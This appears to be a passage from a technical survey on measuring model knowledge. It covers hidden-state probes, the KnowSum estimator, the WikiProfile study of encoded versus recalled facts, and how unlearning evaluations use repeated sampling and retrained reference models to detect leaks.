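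Which facts count as hidden still depends on how researchers read the hidden states. Ruscio and Thompson used two other methods with broadly similar success rates, but all three found the correct token in only 10% to 16% of failures. The model was also not close to giving these answers. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct token, they recovered it less often in failures where one of the other methods had found it than in comparable failures where that method had not.

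They also found 18 to 45 cases per model where one prompt format worked and another failed for the same question. Copying an internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one recovered the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. The format therefore affected how strongly information about the specific fact reached the output. If Gekhman and colleagues had also varied the wording, their models might have produced some of the facts that never appeared in a thousand samples.

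Probes often work poorly on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on one dataset scored an AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, where 0.5 is chance. Training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 for most models. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes can fail to transfer, but *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements could filter out false sampled answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested on the same four relations, so their comparison doesn't depend on transfer, but the 7.2% may not apply to other kinds of facts.

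*LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies using probes, like those using prompts, rarely check what the model saw in training. A high rank for the correct spouse could therefore come from a stored fact or from an inference about which name fits best.

### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Other methods look for unexpressed knowledge using only a model's answers, without access to its hidden states. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* takes this approach. So does *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which uses a statistical method called KnowSum to estimate how many theorems and diseases a model can name.

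KnowSum adapts a method for estimating how many species a survey has missed. If an ecologist sees many species exactly once, the survey probably missed many others. Li and colleagues asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, removed names they couldn't find in reference sources, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then counted how many theorems appeared exactly once (n₁), twice (n₂) and so on.

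The method assumes that each item appears at random at its own fixed rate. If an item is expected to appear λ times in the first round, the chance that it is absent from that round but appears in a second round t times as long is

e^(−λ) (1 − e^(−tλ))

Writing the part in brackets as a power series and adding up over all items gives an estimate based only on the counts:

new items ≈ t n₁ − t² n₂ + t³ n₃ − …

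For example, if 100 theorems appeared once, 40 twice, 20 three times and 10 four times, with none more often, a second round of the same length (t = 1) should produce about 100 − 40 + 20 − 10 = 70 new ones. For long extrapolations the powers of t become enormous and the estimate swings wildly. Li and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version, which keeps only the first k counts and gives n_s the weight

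−(−t)^s × P(at least s successes in k trials, each with probability 1/(t + 1))

They set t = 100 and chose k from 6, 8 and 10. With k = 8, each theorem seen once adds about 7.7 unseen theorems to the estimate, each one seen twice subtracts 26, and each one seen three times adds 52. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few counts of rare names.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
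|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |

Li and colleagues point out that ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 but has a higher estimated total, as its larger training set would suggest. Other estimates are much less plausible. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to know nearly three times as many diseases as ChatGPT-4o, or more than six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates probably reflect how much a model varies its lists as well as what it knows. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher sampling temperature all raised the estimates, even though they don't change what a model has stored.

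The assumption of independent, fixed rates is also doubtful, because a model that has just listed one theorem may be more likely to list a related one and less likely to repeat itself. Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest. The published totals extrapolate to a hundred times the data.

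Li and colleagues chose t = 100 partly because the estimates level off at around t = 80. But this would happen with any data, because for a fixed k the weights approach constants as t grows (8, −28, 56 and so on for k = 8). The levelling off therefore doesn't show that a model has run out of theorems. They acknowledge that naming a theorem is not the same as understanding it.

The same formula could estimate how many more facts a larger pool of templates would reveal, using the number of facts with exactly one hit, two hits and so on. Lucky guesses would inflate the estimate, because they often produce a single hit and the formula counts each single hit as evidence of several more facts. The formula would also miss most of the facts behind Gekhman and colleagues' 7.2%. KnowSum predicts what a model would say if researchers kept asking, and some of the answers behind that 7.2% are so improbable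 that even a hundred thousand samples might not include them.

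## Encoded or known: the 2026 WikiProfile study

A model that answers a question wrongly may still produce the fact when it is given the passage it probably learned the fact from. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses such passages to separate facts a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but can't recall when asked (lost keys). Unlike the probes that Gekhman and colleagues trained, this method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes four out of four.

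### One success out of two, or four out of four

WikiProfile, the benchmark they built, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One example is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Six tasks determine whether a model has stored this fact and whether it knows it:

| Task | What the model sees | Correct answer |
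|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia passage, cut off after "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two wordings | Only a question about which bassist formed Love and Money | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Only a question about which band Bobby Paterson formed | Love and Money |

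The passages have a median length of 100 words and stop just before the answer. Four more tasks repeat the direct and reverse questions in multiple-choice form.

The model answers each task eight times, with sampling, and another model marks the answers. The grade for a task q leaves out refusals and answers that are only partly right:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

If E_f stands for the two tasks with the passage and Q_f for the four questions without it, then

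- a model encodes fact f if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E_f
- a model knows fact f if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q_f.

The threshold makes this "any" rule much stricter than upper-limit coverage. A guess that is right one time in ten has a 57% chance of being right at least once in eight answers, but only a 0.04% chance of being right in five or more. Lucky draws therefore explain almost none of the encoded facts. But a correct guess that the model makes every time, for example because the passage strongly suggests it, passes the threshold. Encoding stayed close to saturation in the best models when the threshold was raised to 0.99, but that wouldn't remove these consistent guesses.

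Calderon and colleagues turn reasoning off for the encoding tasks because a model that reasons before answering could work out the answer from other facts. It might infer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk because the band came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that hosted new bands. A correct answer would then not show that the model had stored this fact.

They ask the four questions both with and without reasoning, which gives five profiles:

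| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes, without reasoning |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with reasoning |
| Recall failure | yes | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with reasoning |
| Encoding failure | no | no |

For every model, at most about 0.5% of facts were known without reasoning but not encoded. The encoding tasks therefore seem to miss very few of the facts that a model can readily state.

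### What the models stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers. These are the results for seven of the models, as shares of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
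| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. But Gemini 3 Pro did not directly recall 26% of the facts even though it had encoded them, and for GPT-5 this figure was 34%. Letting the models reason reduced these figures to 11% and 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the best models is now recall rather than storage.

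The WikiProfile study also argues that a larger model stores more facts but isn't necessarily better at accessing them. Its figures for the Gemma family suggest that larger models improve at both. The smallest Gemma model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, the 4-billion-parameter model 24%, and the largest 47%. Recall failures still became more common with size, because the larger models had encoded many more facts.

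The 95% to 98% figure applies only to a selected set of facts. They all come from Wikipedia introductions, and Calderon and colleagues discarded a fact if a search-based check found any of its questions ambiguous. A model may have stored a much smaller share of facts from less prominent sources.

An August 2026 summary of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* covers the same 13 models, so it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed in later models. Newer versions don't always do better. GPT-5.2 encoded fewer facts than GPT-5 and knew fewer of them, with or without reasoning.

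### How much of the gap comes from the rules

*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), an unsigned commentary, objects that a loose test of storage and a strict test of recall will produce a gap for any model. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 96% of facts, but all four questions for only 41%. The gap would be 55 points even though each question is no harder for the model than each encoding task. In practice, a model tends to pass or fail tasks about the same fact together, so the scoring rules alone would create a smaller gap.

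The published results for GPT-5 show how much the "all" rule matters. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. So it passed both questions in at least one direction for about 92% (82.9 + 74 − 65). This means that for nearly eight in ten of the encoded facts that GPT-5 did not directly recall, it could answer reliably in one direction but not the other.

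Whether these count as lost keys depends on what knowing a fact should require. A user who asks who played bass in Love and Money doesn't need the model to name the band when given the bassist. The stricter definition makes more sense for a model that has to use the same fact in many ways.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* argues that the shape of the gap is better evidence than its size. It points to the comparison between facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

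| | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Directly recalled, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models have stored most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. According to the commentary, if the gap came only from the choice of thresholds, the two differences should have risen or fallen together.

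But nearly all facts pass the encoding test, so the pass rates for rare and popular facts can't differ much. Facts from rarely visited pages were eleven times as likely as popular ones to fail the encoding test (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to fail direct recall (36.7% against 15.4%). Rarity may therefore affect storage at least as much as recall. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on rare facts were still recall failures, provided that the encoding test correctly identifies which facts the model has stored.

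Page visits are also an indirect measure of how often a model saw a fact in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study that estimates the size of models from what they know, argues that the number of training documents stating the specific fact matters most. Page views are a better guide to this number than the count of links to an entity's pages in other languages, according to the paper. Still, a popular page can contain a fact that few other documents mention.

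Reversed questions were harder for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is known as the reversal curse, in which a model that learned "A is B" can't produce A when given B. But in multiple-choice form, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have stored the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

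The multiple-choice results support the claim that the models have stored the facts, but not that they have stored the link in both directions. If the options for Bobby Paterson's band include Love and Money, a model can start from that name and check whether the band's bassist was Paterson, following the link in its original direction. The open question doesn't give the band's name, so a model that has stored the link only in that direction could fail it and still answer the multiple-choice version correctly.

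### Could the passage give the answer away?

A hundred words about a subject might let a model guess an answer it never stored. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove such guessable facts, instructing it to reject cases such as completing "Airlink is based in Johannesburg" with South Africa. Three rounds of checks for uniqueness and difficulty kept 36% of the 33,709 candidate answers. A later check, partly for questions that were too easy, removed 31.5% of the facts that reached it.

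Some examples in the paper suggest that guessable answers could still pass the filter. The instructions describe "tennis player" as an excellent choice for completing a passage that calls Liam Broady a British professional, but a model could get this right by naming common sports. Another acceptable question asks what condition left Erika Nordby, a Canadian child, without a heartbeat for two hours before doctors revived her. A reader with some medical knowledge could guess the answer, hypothermia. These examples come from documents outside the benchmark, but they show what the filter was designed to accept. Gemini 2.5 Pro also encoded 97.5% of the final facts, so it may have been a poor judge of which answers a model could guess without having stored them.

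The smallest Gemma model was given the same passages and failed the encoding test for 85% of the facts, a rough sign that most of the answers are not obvious from the passage. Its 14% pass rate includes both guesses and facts it had stored. But a larger model is better at both guessing and storing facts, so 14% is not an upper limit on how many answers Gemini 3 Pro could guess.

For the best models, guessing would have to be very successful to change the conclusion. If a model has stored a share s of the facts and guesses a share g of the rest, then

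encoded share = s + (1 − s)g

If Gemini 3 Pro had stored only 80% of the facts, it would have to guess about 90% of the remaining answers correctly to reach 98.1%. This seems implausible for names, dates and numbers. Guessing matters more for weaker models. If Gemma 3 27B could correctly guess 40% of the answers it hadn't stored, its encoded share of 76.4% would mean it had stored only 61%.

GPT-5's answers to the questions without a passage support the same conclusion. It reliably answered in at least one direction for about 92% of the facts it encoded, or 88% of all facts. Some of these answers may also be guesses, but the Wikipedia passage can't have helped with them.

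A passage can also help a model recall a fact without revealing the answer. In the small models that Jang and colleagues trained on invented facts, recall depended on how closely the end of the prompt matched the training sentence. Accuracy was 2% when the prompt repeated only the last word before the answer, 42% with the last two words, 59% with three and 97% with four. The completion task in WikiProfile restores all of these words, so it is sensitive to facts that a model has stored but rarely produces.

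Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried to separate hints from stored facts directly by giving 16 open models the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on English questions with answers of at least two tokens. But the token can help a model guess as well as recall. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without having stored the fact.

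To test whether the first token of the correct answer helped only by hinting at the type of answer, the WikiProfile study paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities. It tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer, and compared cases in which the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability. In the four models tested this way, the model continued more confidently after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the token were only a hint. The models therefore had some information about the correct answers, but the margin is small enough that many of the corrected errors could still be guesses.

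The WikiProfile test excludes reasoning and requires most of the answers to be correct. This is much stricter than the test Sok and colleagues describe, which requires one correct answer in 16 attempts with reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues report no control that uses facts the models could not have stored. Testing a model on passages about events after its training data ends would directly measure how often it can guess from context. If the best models completed only a few percent of these passages correctly, there would be little doubt about the 95% to 98% figure. The benchmark may already contain a few such facts, since one question is about which institution borrowed a fossil in December 2024.

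### What reasoning recovers

In models trained to reason before answering, 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known became known with reasoning, compared with less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has stored. Another reason they prefer this explanation to inference is that each WikiProfile fact is a single statement that needs no chain of deductions.

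The contrast also supports the encoding test, because the facts that passed behaved differently from those that failed. But very few facts failed in the best models. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40, and reasoning recovered about six of them. These facts are probably also harder in other ways. A model that hasn't stored when a little-known band formed may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that inference could explain part of the contrast.

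Calderon and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that reasoning only makes a model's answers more varied. For most of the models trained to reason, reasoning also raised the share of questions they got right in nearly all attempts, which more variety alone wouldn't do. But the larger Gemma models, which the researchers prompted to think step by step, got at least one answer right more often and were consistently right less often. For these models, an upper-limit count would have made reasoning look like a clear improvement.

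Reasoning improved recall most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 points for direct ones, which reduced the difference between the two question types from 9 points to 2.

### Does wording still matter?

WikiProfile asks each direct and reverse question in two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational. Calderon and colleagues compared success rates for the two wordings in 104 tests (13 models, with and without reasoning, on four pairs of questions). After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant differences and concluded that phrasing does not distort their results.

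This is good evidence that neither wording was much harder on average, although small differences could have gone unnoticed. The study used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a cautious correction for multiple comparisons. If only one of the 104 comparisons had involved a real difference, its p-value would have needed to be below about 0.0001 to count as significant. For two wordings that each succeed on about 80% of 2,150 facts, an ordinary unpaired test would need a difference of nearly 5 percentage points to reach that threshold.

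Equal averages also don't show that a model gets the same facts right under both wordings. If it gets 1,600 of 2,000 facts right under each wording, these could be the same 1,600 facts, in which case rewording adds nothing. But the two sets could also share only 1,200 facts. Each wording would then add 400 facts that the model missed under the other, so the model would get every fact right under at least one wording but only 60% right under both.

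*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* therefore goes too far in treating the 104 tests as ruling out wording as a cause of errors. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing can change the grades of many questions while barely changing the average. If the same happens in WikiProfile, some of the facts it counts as recall failures are ones that a model knows under one wording but not the other, since the "all" rule requires both.

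The two wordings are also quite similar. Both are clear, complete questions, and Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact for which either wording was ambiguous. Pooling answers across the two wordings therefore can't show how much a badly worded question or an unusual format would lower a model's score.

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that current models are steadier under simple rewording than under larger changes to the request:

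- *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) cites work by Wolfram and Schein, who asked about city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The answers were fairly consistent across prompts but often contradicted the models' answers about related facts.
- *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) placed several factual questions in one longer request. Accuracy fell from 51% for facts early in the response to 30% for later ones.
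- *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared asking a question directly with splitting it into steps. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine several facts, consistency between the two methods was only 59.7% even among the most accurate models. Some of this disagreement may come from errors in combining the facts rather than in recalling them.

Newer models aren't always more consistent. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) tested whether models give the same facts to people from different demographic groups. GPT-5 was among the three most consistent models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent than the older and smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

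For current models, replacing one clear question with another probably changes the overall score very little. A single prompt can still underestimate what a model has stored, but the evidence from WikiProfile is mainly about the direction of the question and whether the model can reason before answering. Calderon and colleagues could use the answers they already have to measure the effect of wording, by counting the facts each model gets right under only one of the two wordings.

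## Unlearning tests that count a single correct answer

Unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen information from a trained model. Someone may have asked for their private data to be deleted, a publisher may object to the use of its articles, or the information may be dangerous. Retraining the model without the data would be cleanest, but it usually costs too much for a large model. Researchers instead adjust the trained model, for example by making the unwanted answers less probable or by training it to refuse.

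In the studies discussed so far, a lucky guess could make a model look more knowledgeable than it was. In unlearning, a single correct answer may itself be the harm, for example if one answer in a hundred reveals somebody's medical history. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to use the any-answer rate. But some also treat it as evidence that the model still stores the information, and that claim needs a control for lucky guesses.

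### From one greedy answer to 128 samples

Most early tests asked each question once, with greedy decoding. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, showed that this can miss leaks. They repeatedly sampled answers from a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the expected keyword. They then used the number of leaks to calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next answer would leak. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the books, but the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. If none of a thousand samples leaked, a 95% bound would still be above zero, but only 0.3%.

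Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into an any-answer rate. They score each sampled answer S from 0 to 1 by how much of the removed information it reveals, and define

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

The metric is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If every score is 0 or 1, it is the chance that at least one answer leaks, which is the same as Pass@k. The paper estimates the metric for smaller k from 200 answers per question.

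Their main benchmark was TOFU, which has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. A small Llama model with 1 billion parameters first learned about all 200, and each unlearning method then tried to remove 20 of them, or 400 questions. Another model judged whether a reader would infer the correct answer from each response. These are the results for five unlearning methods, the original model, and a model that never learned about the 20 authors:

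| Model | Greedy | 1 sample | Any of 8 | Any of 32 | Any of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 57.0% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | not given | 4.9% | 20.4% | 37.2% | 60.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | not given | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
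| Retrained without the 20 authors | 8.3% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |

For NPO, a widely used method, the rate rose from 19.0% with one greedy answer to 74.5% with 128 samples. The number of samples (k) can also change which method looks better. LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO up to 64 samples but more at 128.

The other two benchmarks gave less uniform results. On MUSE-News, which has 100 questions about BBC articles, the score measures how many of the answer's words appear in the response. NPO's score rose from 23% with one sample to 94% with 128, close to the original model's 97%. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, a method called RMU leaked more with more samples, but NPO stayed at 26%, about chance for four options. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time.

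They concluded that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting.

### The model that never saw the data

The last row of the TOFU table weakens that conclusion. The retrained model learned about the other 180 authors but never saw the 20 that the methods were meant to remove. It still answered 62.2% of the questions about those 20 correctly at least once in 128 attempts. The authors are invented, so it can't have learned the answers elsewhere.

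Several things could produce so many correct answers. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, point out that many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, and an unsure model will almost certainly give both in 128 attempts. The invented authors may also resemble one another. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. Grading errors would add up too. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of incorrect answers, it would accept at least one of 128 incorrect answers about 72% of the time.

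Subtracting the retrained model's rate gives a very different picture of what sampling revealed:

| Points above or below the retrained model | Greedy | 1 sample | Any of 32 | Any of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +26.0 | +11.9 | +28.3 | +26.4 |
| GradDiff | +21.2 | +9.2 | +21.7 | +21.3 |
| NPO | +10.7 | +3.7 | +12.1 | +12.3 |
| BLUR-NPO | +1.2 | −6.0 | −7.1 | −7.0 |

The NPO model probably retains something about the authors. But its lead over the retrained model was almost as large with one greedy answer as with 128 samples, so most of the rise from 19.0% to 74.5% would have happened without any stored information. The retrained model, which has nothing to leak, scores higher than BLUR-NPO's 55.2%, so that score does not by itself indicate a serious leak. The comparison uses only one retrained model, and another training run might give a somewhat different baseline.

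The retrained model for MUSE-News also produced some of the removed answers. One question asks which number will replace route 666 on a bus line to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model's greedy answer was nonsense, but one of its 64 samples gave the correct number, 669, which is easy to guess from the old one.

Tests of general knowledge rarely have a control model retrained without the fact being tested, because nobody retrains a large model just to leave out one fact. The earlier estimates of guessing relied on formulas or on proposals such as a shuffled answer key. A retrained model's answers measure guessing directly, including guesses based on names, the wording of the question and facts about similar people.

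### A small comparison

Suppose a test has 100 questions about deleted data. Forty are yes-or-no, and the other 60 ask for a name or date. A reference model that never saw the data answers yes or no at random and guesses the right name or date 0.2% of the time. An unlearned model does the same, except that it still has a 5% chance of giving the correct answer for 15 of the names and dates. A third model behaves like the unlearned model but refuses to answer the yes-or-no questions.

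| Model | One answer | Any of 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 46% |
| Unlearned | 21% | 58% |
| Unlearned, with refusals | 1% | 18% |

The 58% is hard to interpret without the reference model's 46%. The 12-point difference is close to the 15 answers that the unlearned model still has. With one answer per question, the two models are less than a point apart, so repeated sampling here finds information that a single answer would miss.

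The third model has the same 15 answers, but its total is far below the reference model's. Anyone who compared only the totals would conclude that the removal had worked. Comparing the models question by question would reveal the 15 names and dates that the unlearned model gets right much more often than the reference model does. For the same reason, BLUR-NPO's low total doesn't prove that it removed everything about the 20 authors.

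### Can it come out, and is it still stored?

The any-answer rate is direct evidence that a model can output the information, at least for the tested questions, sampling settings and number of attempts. No reference model is needed if the text itself is harmful, as with dangerous instructions, because it is equally harmful whether the model guessed or remembered it. This doesn't hold for private facts, since a model that gives 128 different dates of birth for someone hasn't revealed which one is right.

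A high rate alone can't establish whether the model still stores the information. A rate well above the reference model's is good evidence that the removed data still influences the answers. If the rate is equal or lower, the model may still store the information even if it never appears in the answers.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model can contain information that does not affect its answers. A model's last layer converts its hidden state into a score for each word, and only the differences between scores affect the answer. If a change in the hidden state raises every score by the same amount, the output probabilities stay the same. No number of sampled answers would reveal information encoded in such a change.

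They also looked for such information in practice by training a new output layer to read hidden states, using some of the removed questions and answers, and testing it on the rest. One question asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The NPO model answered 2004, but the new layer produced the correct year, 2005. A year near the correct one is not hard to guess, and the new layer could have learned patterns from the answers used to train it. Training the same kind of layer on a model that was not trained on the data would show how much of its success came from guessing or such patterns.

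Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only when the aim is a model that behaves like one retrained without the data. They treat suppressing answers, through refusals or other means, as a different and often useful goal. Under their definition, a lower any-answer rate isn't always better. RULE-GradDiff scored 4.1%, compared with 62.2% for the retrained model, so it clearly doesn't behave like a model that never saw the data. Reisizadeh and colleagues designed RULE to sample the model's answers to the questions it must forget, find those that leak, and train the model against them. The low score therefore shows that the model learned to avoid those answers, but not that the information is gone.

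Unusual answers might reveal what a company deleted. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests whether an outsider can tell from a model's answers which questions concern removed data. Its comparison questions have the same style but name authors who appear nowhere in the training data. For a model retrained without the removed data, the outsider does no better than chance, because both groups of authors are equally unfamiliar to the model.

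Retraining the largest models is too expensive, so Yoon and colleagues suggest that researchers use the best available substitute, such as a version of the model saved before it saw the data, and state its limits. They also accept that a retrained model may still give a removed answer if the same fact appears elsewhere in the training data. In their view, the unlearned model should then give it too. But a person whose address keeps appearing in a model's answers would probably not be satisfied, so for privacy the any-answer rate matters even when it matches the reference model's.

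### New wordings and reversed questions

Singh and colleagues pool answers across different wordings of a question rather than across repeated samples. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails under every paraphrase, both with and without other questions and answers in the prompt. This uses upper-limit coverage, where one correct answer is enough, as a safety test. To reduce guessing, they ask only for specific dates, names and places from five little-known historical topics. By this measure, the original model knew 76% of the facts, and after unlearning the figure ranged from 0% to 32%.

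Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, added two more kinds of question. An indirect question leaves out the name of the topic, for example by asking how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, for example which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. There are 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, and each question has 15 variants. These are the shares of facts that at least one variant elicited after training on an older dataset:

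| Model | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

NPO's rise from 16% to 96% comes mostly from the reverse questions, which are weak evidence that the model stores each fact. These questions all have the same answer, so a model that answers "Challenger" to any question about a shuttle disaster could get most of them right without knowing about the 73 seconds. RMU's rise from 4% to 80% is much stronger evidence, because an indirect question still requires the specific detail. An any-answer rate can be more informative if it leaves out questions that share an answer.

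### Tests that may teach the answer

Some tests change the model or fit a prompt to it before checking whether removed answers return. Feng and colleagues argue that such tests can supply the information they appear to recover. In their Phi-1.5 experiment, further training on questions about some authors helped the model answer questions it had not seen, which shows how training could have this effect. A fitted prompt can also carry part of the answer, as discussed earlier. In one experiment, a fitted prompt raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 39.9% to 53.8% in a model that had not unlearned anything.

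This objection doesn't explain every recovery. Singh and colleagues trained unlearned models further on data unrelated to the study's five historical topics. The share of facts that a GradDiff model got right under at least one wording rose from 2% to 51%. Unrelated text is unlikely to have taught it the names and dates, so the model had probably still stored many of them. For a model unlearned with JensUn, the researchers' own method, the share rose only from 0% to 3%.

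The test format also affects measured accuracy. Feng and colleagues found that, with a fitted prompt, an unlearned model got 53.9% of the biology questions right when they scored the option letter it ranked highest, but 26.3% when they scored its written answers. They recommend that evaluators add as little information as possible and test models in the ways people will use them.

Another approach is to test the metrics on models whose training data is known. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on data that included the facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 on data that did not. A good metric should give higher scores to the first group. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with the correct answer, separated the two groups only imperfectly, with an AUC of 0.79. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses the same design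 to compare 20 metrics, and its own metric, which is based on internal states, ranked first.

The same design could help choose k for an any-answer rate. On TOFU, the original model's lead over the retrained one peaked at 28.3 points with 32 samples and fell to 26.4 points by 128. Beyond 32 samples, the retrained model, which lacked the information, narrowed the gap by guessing.
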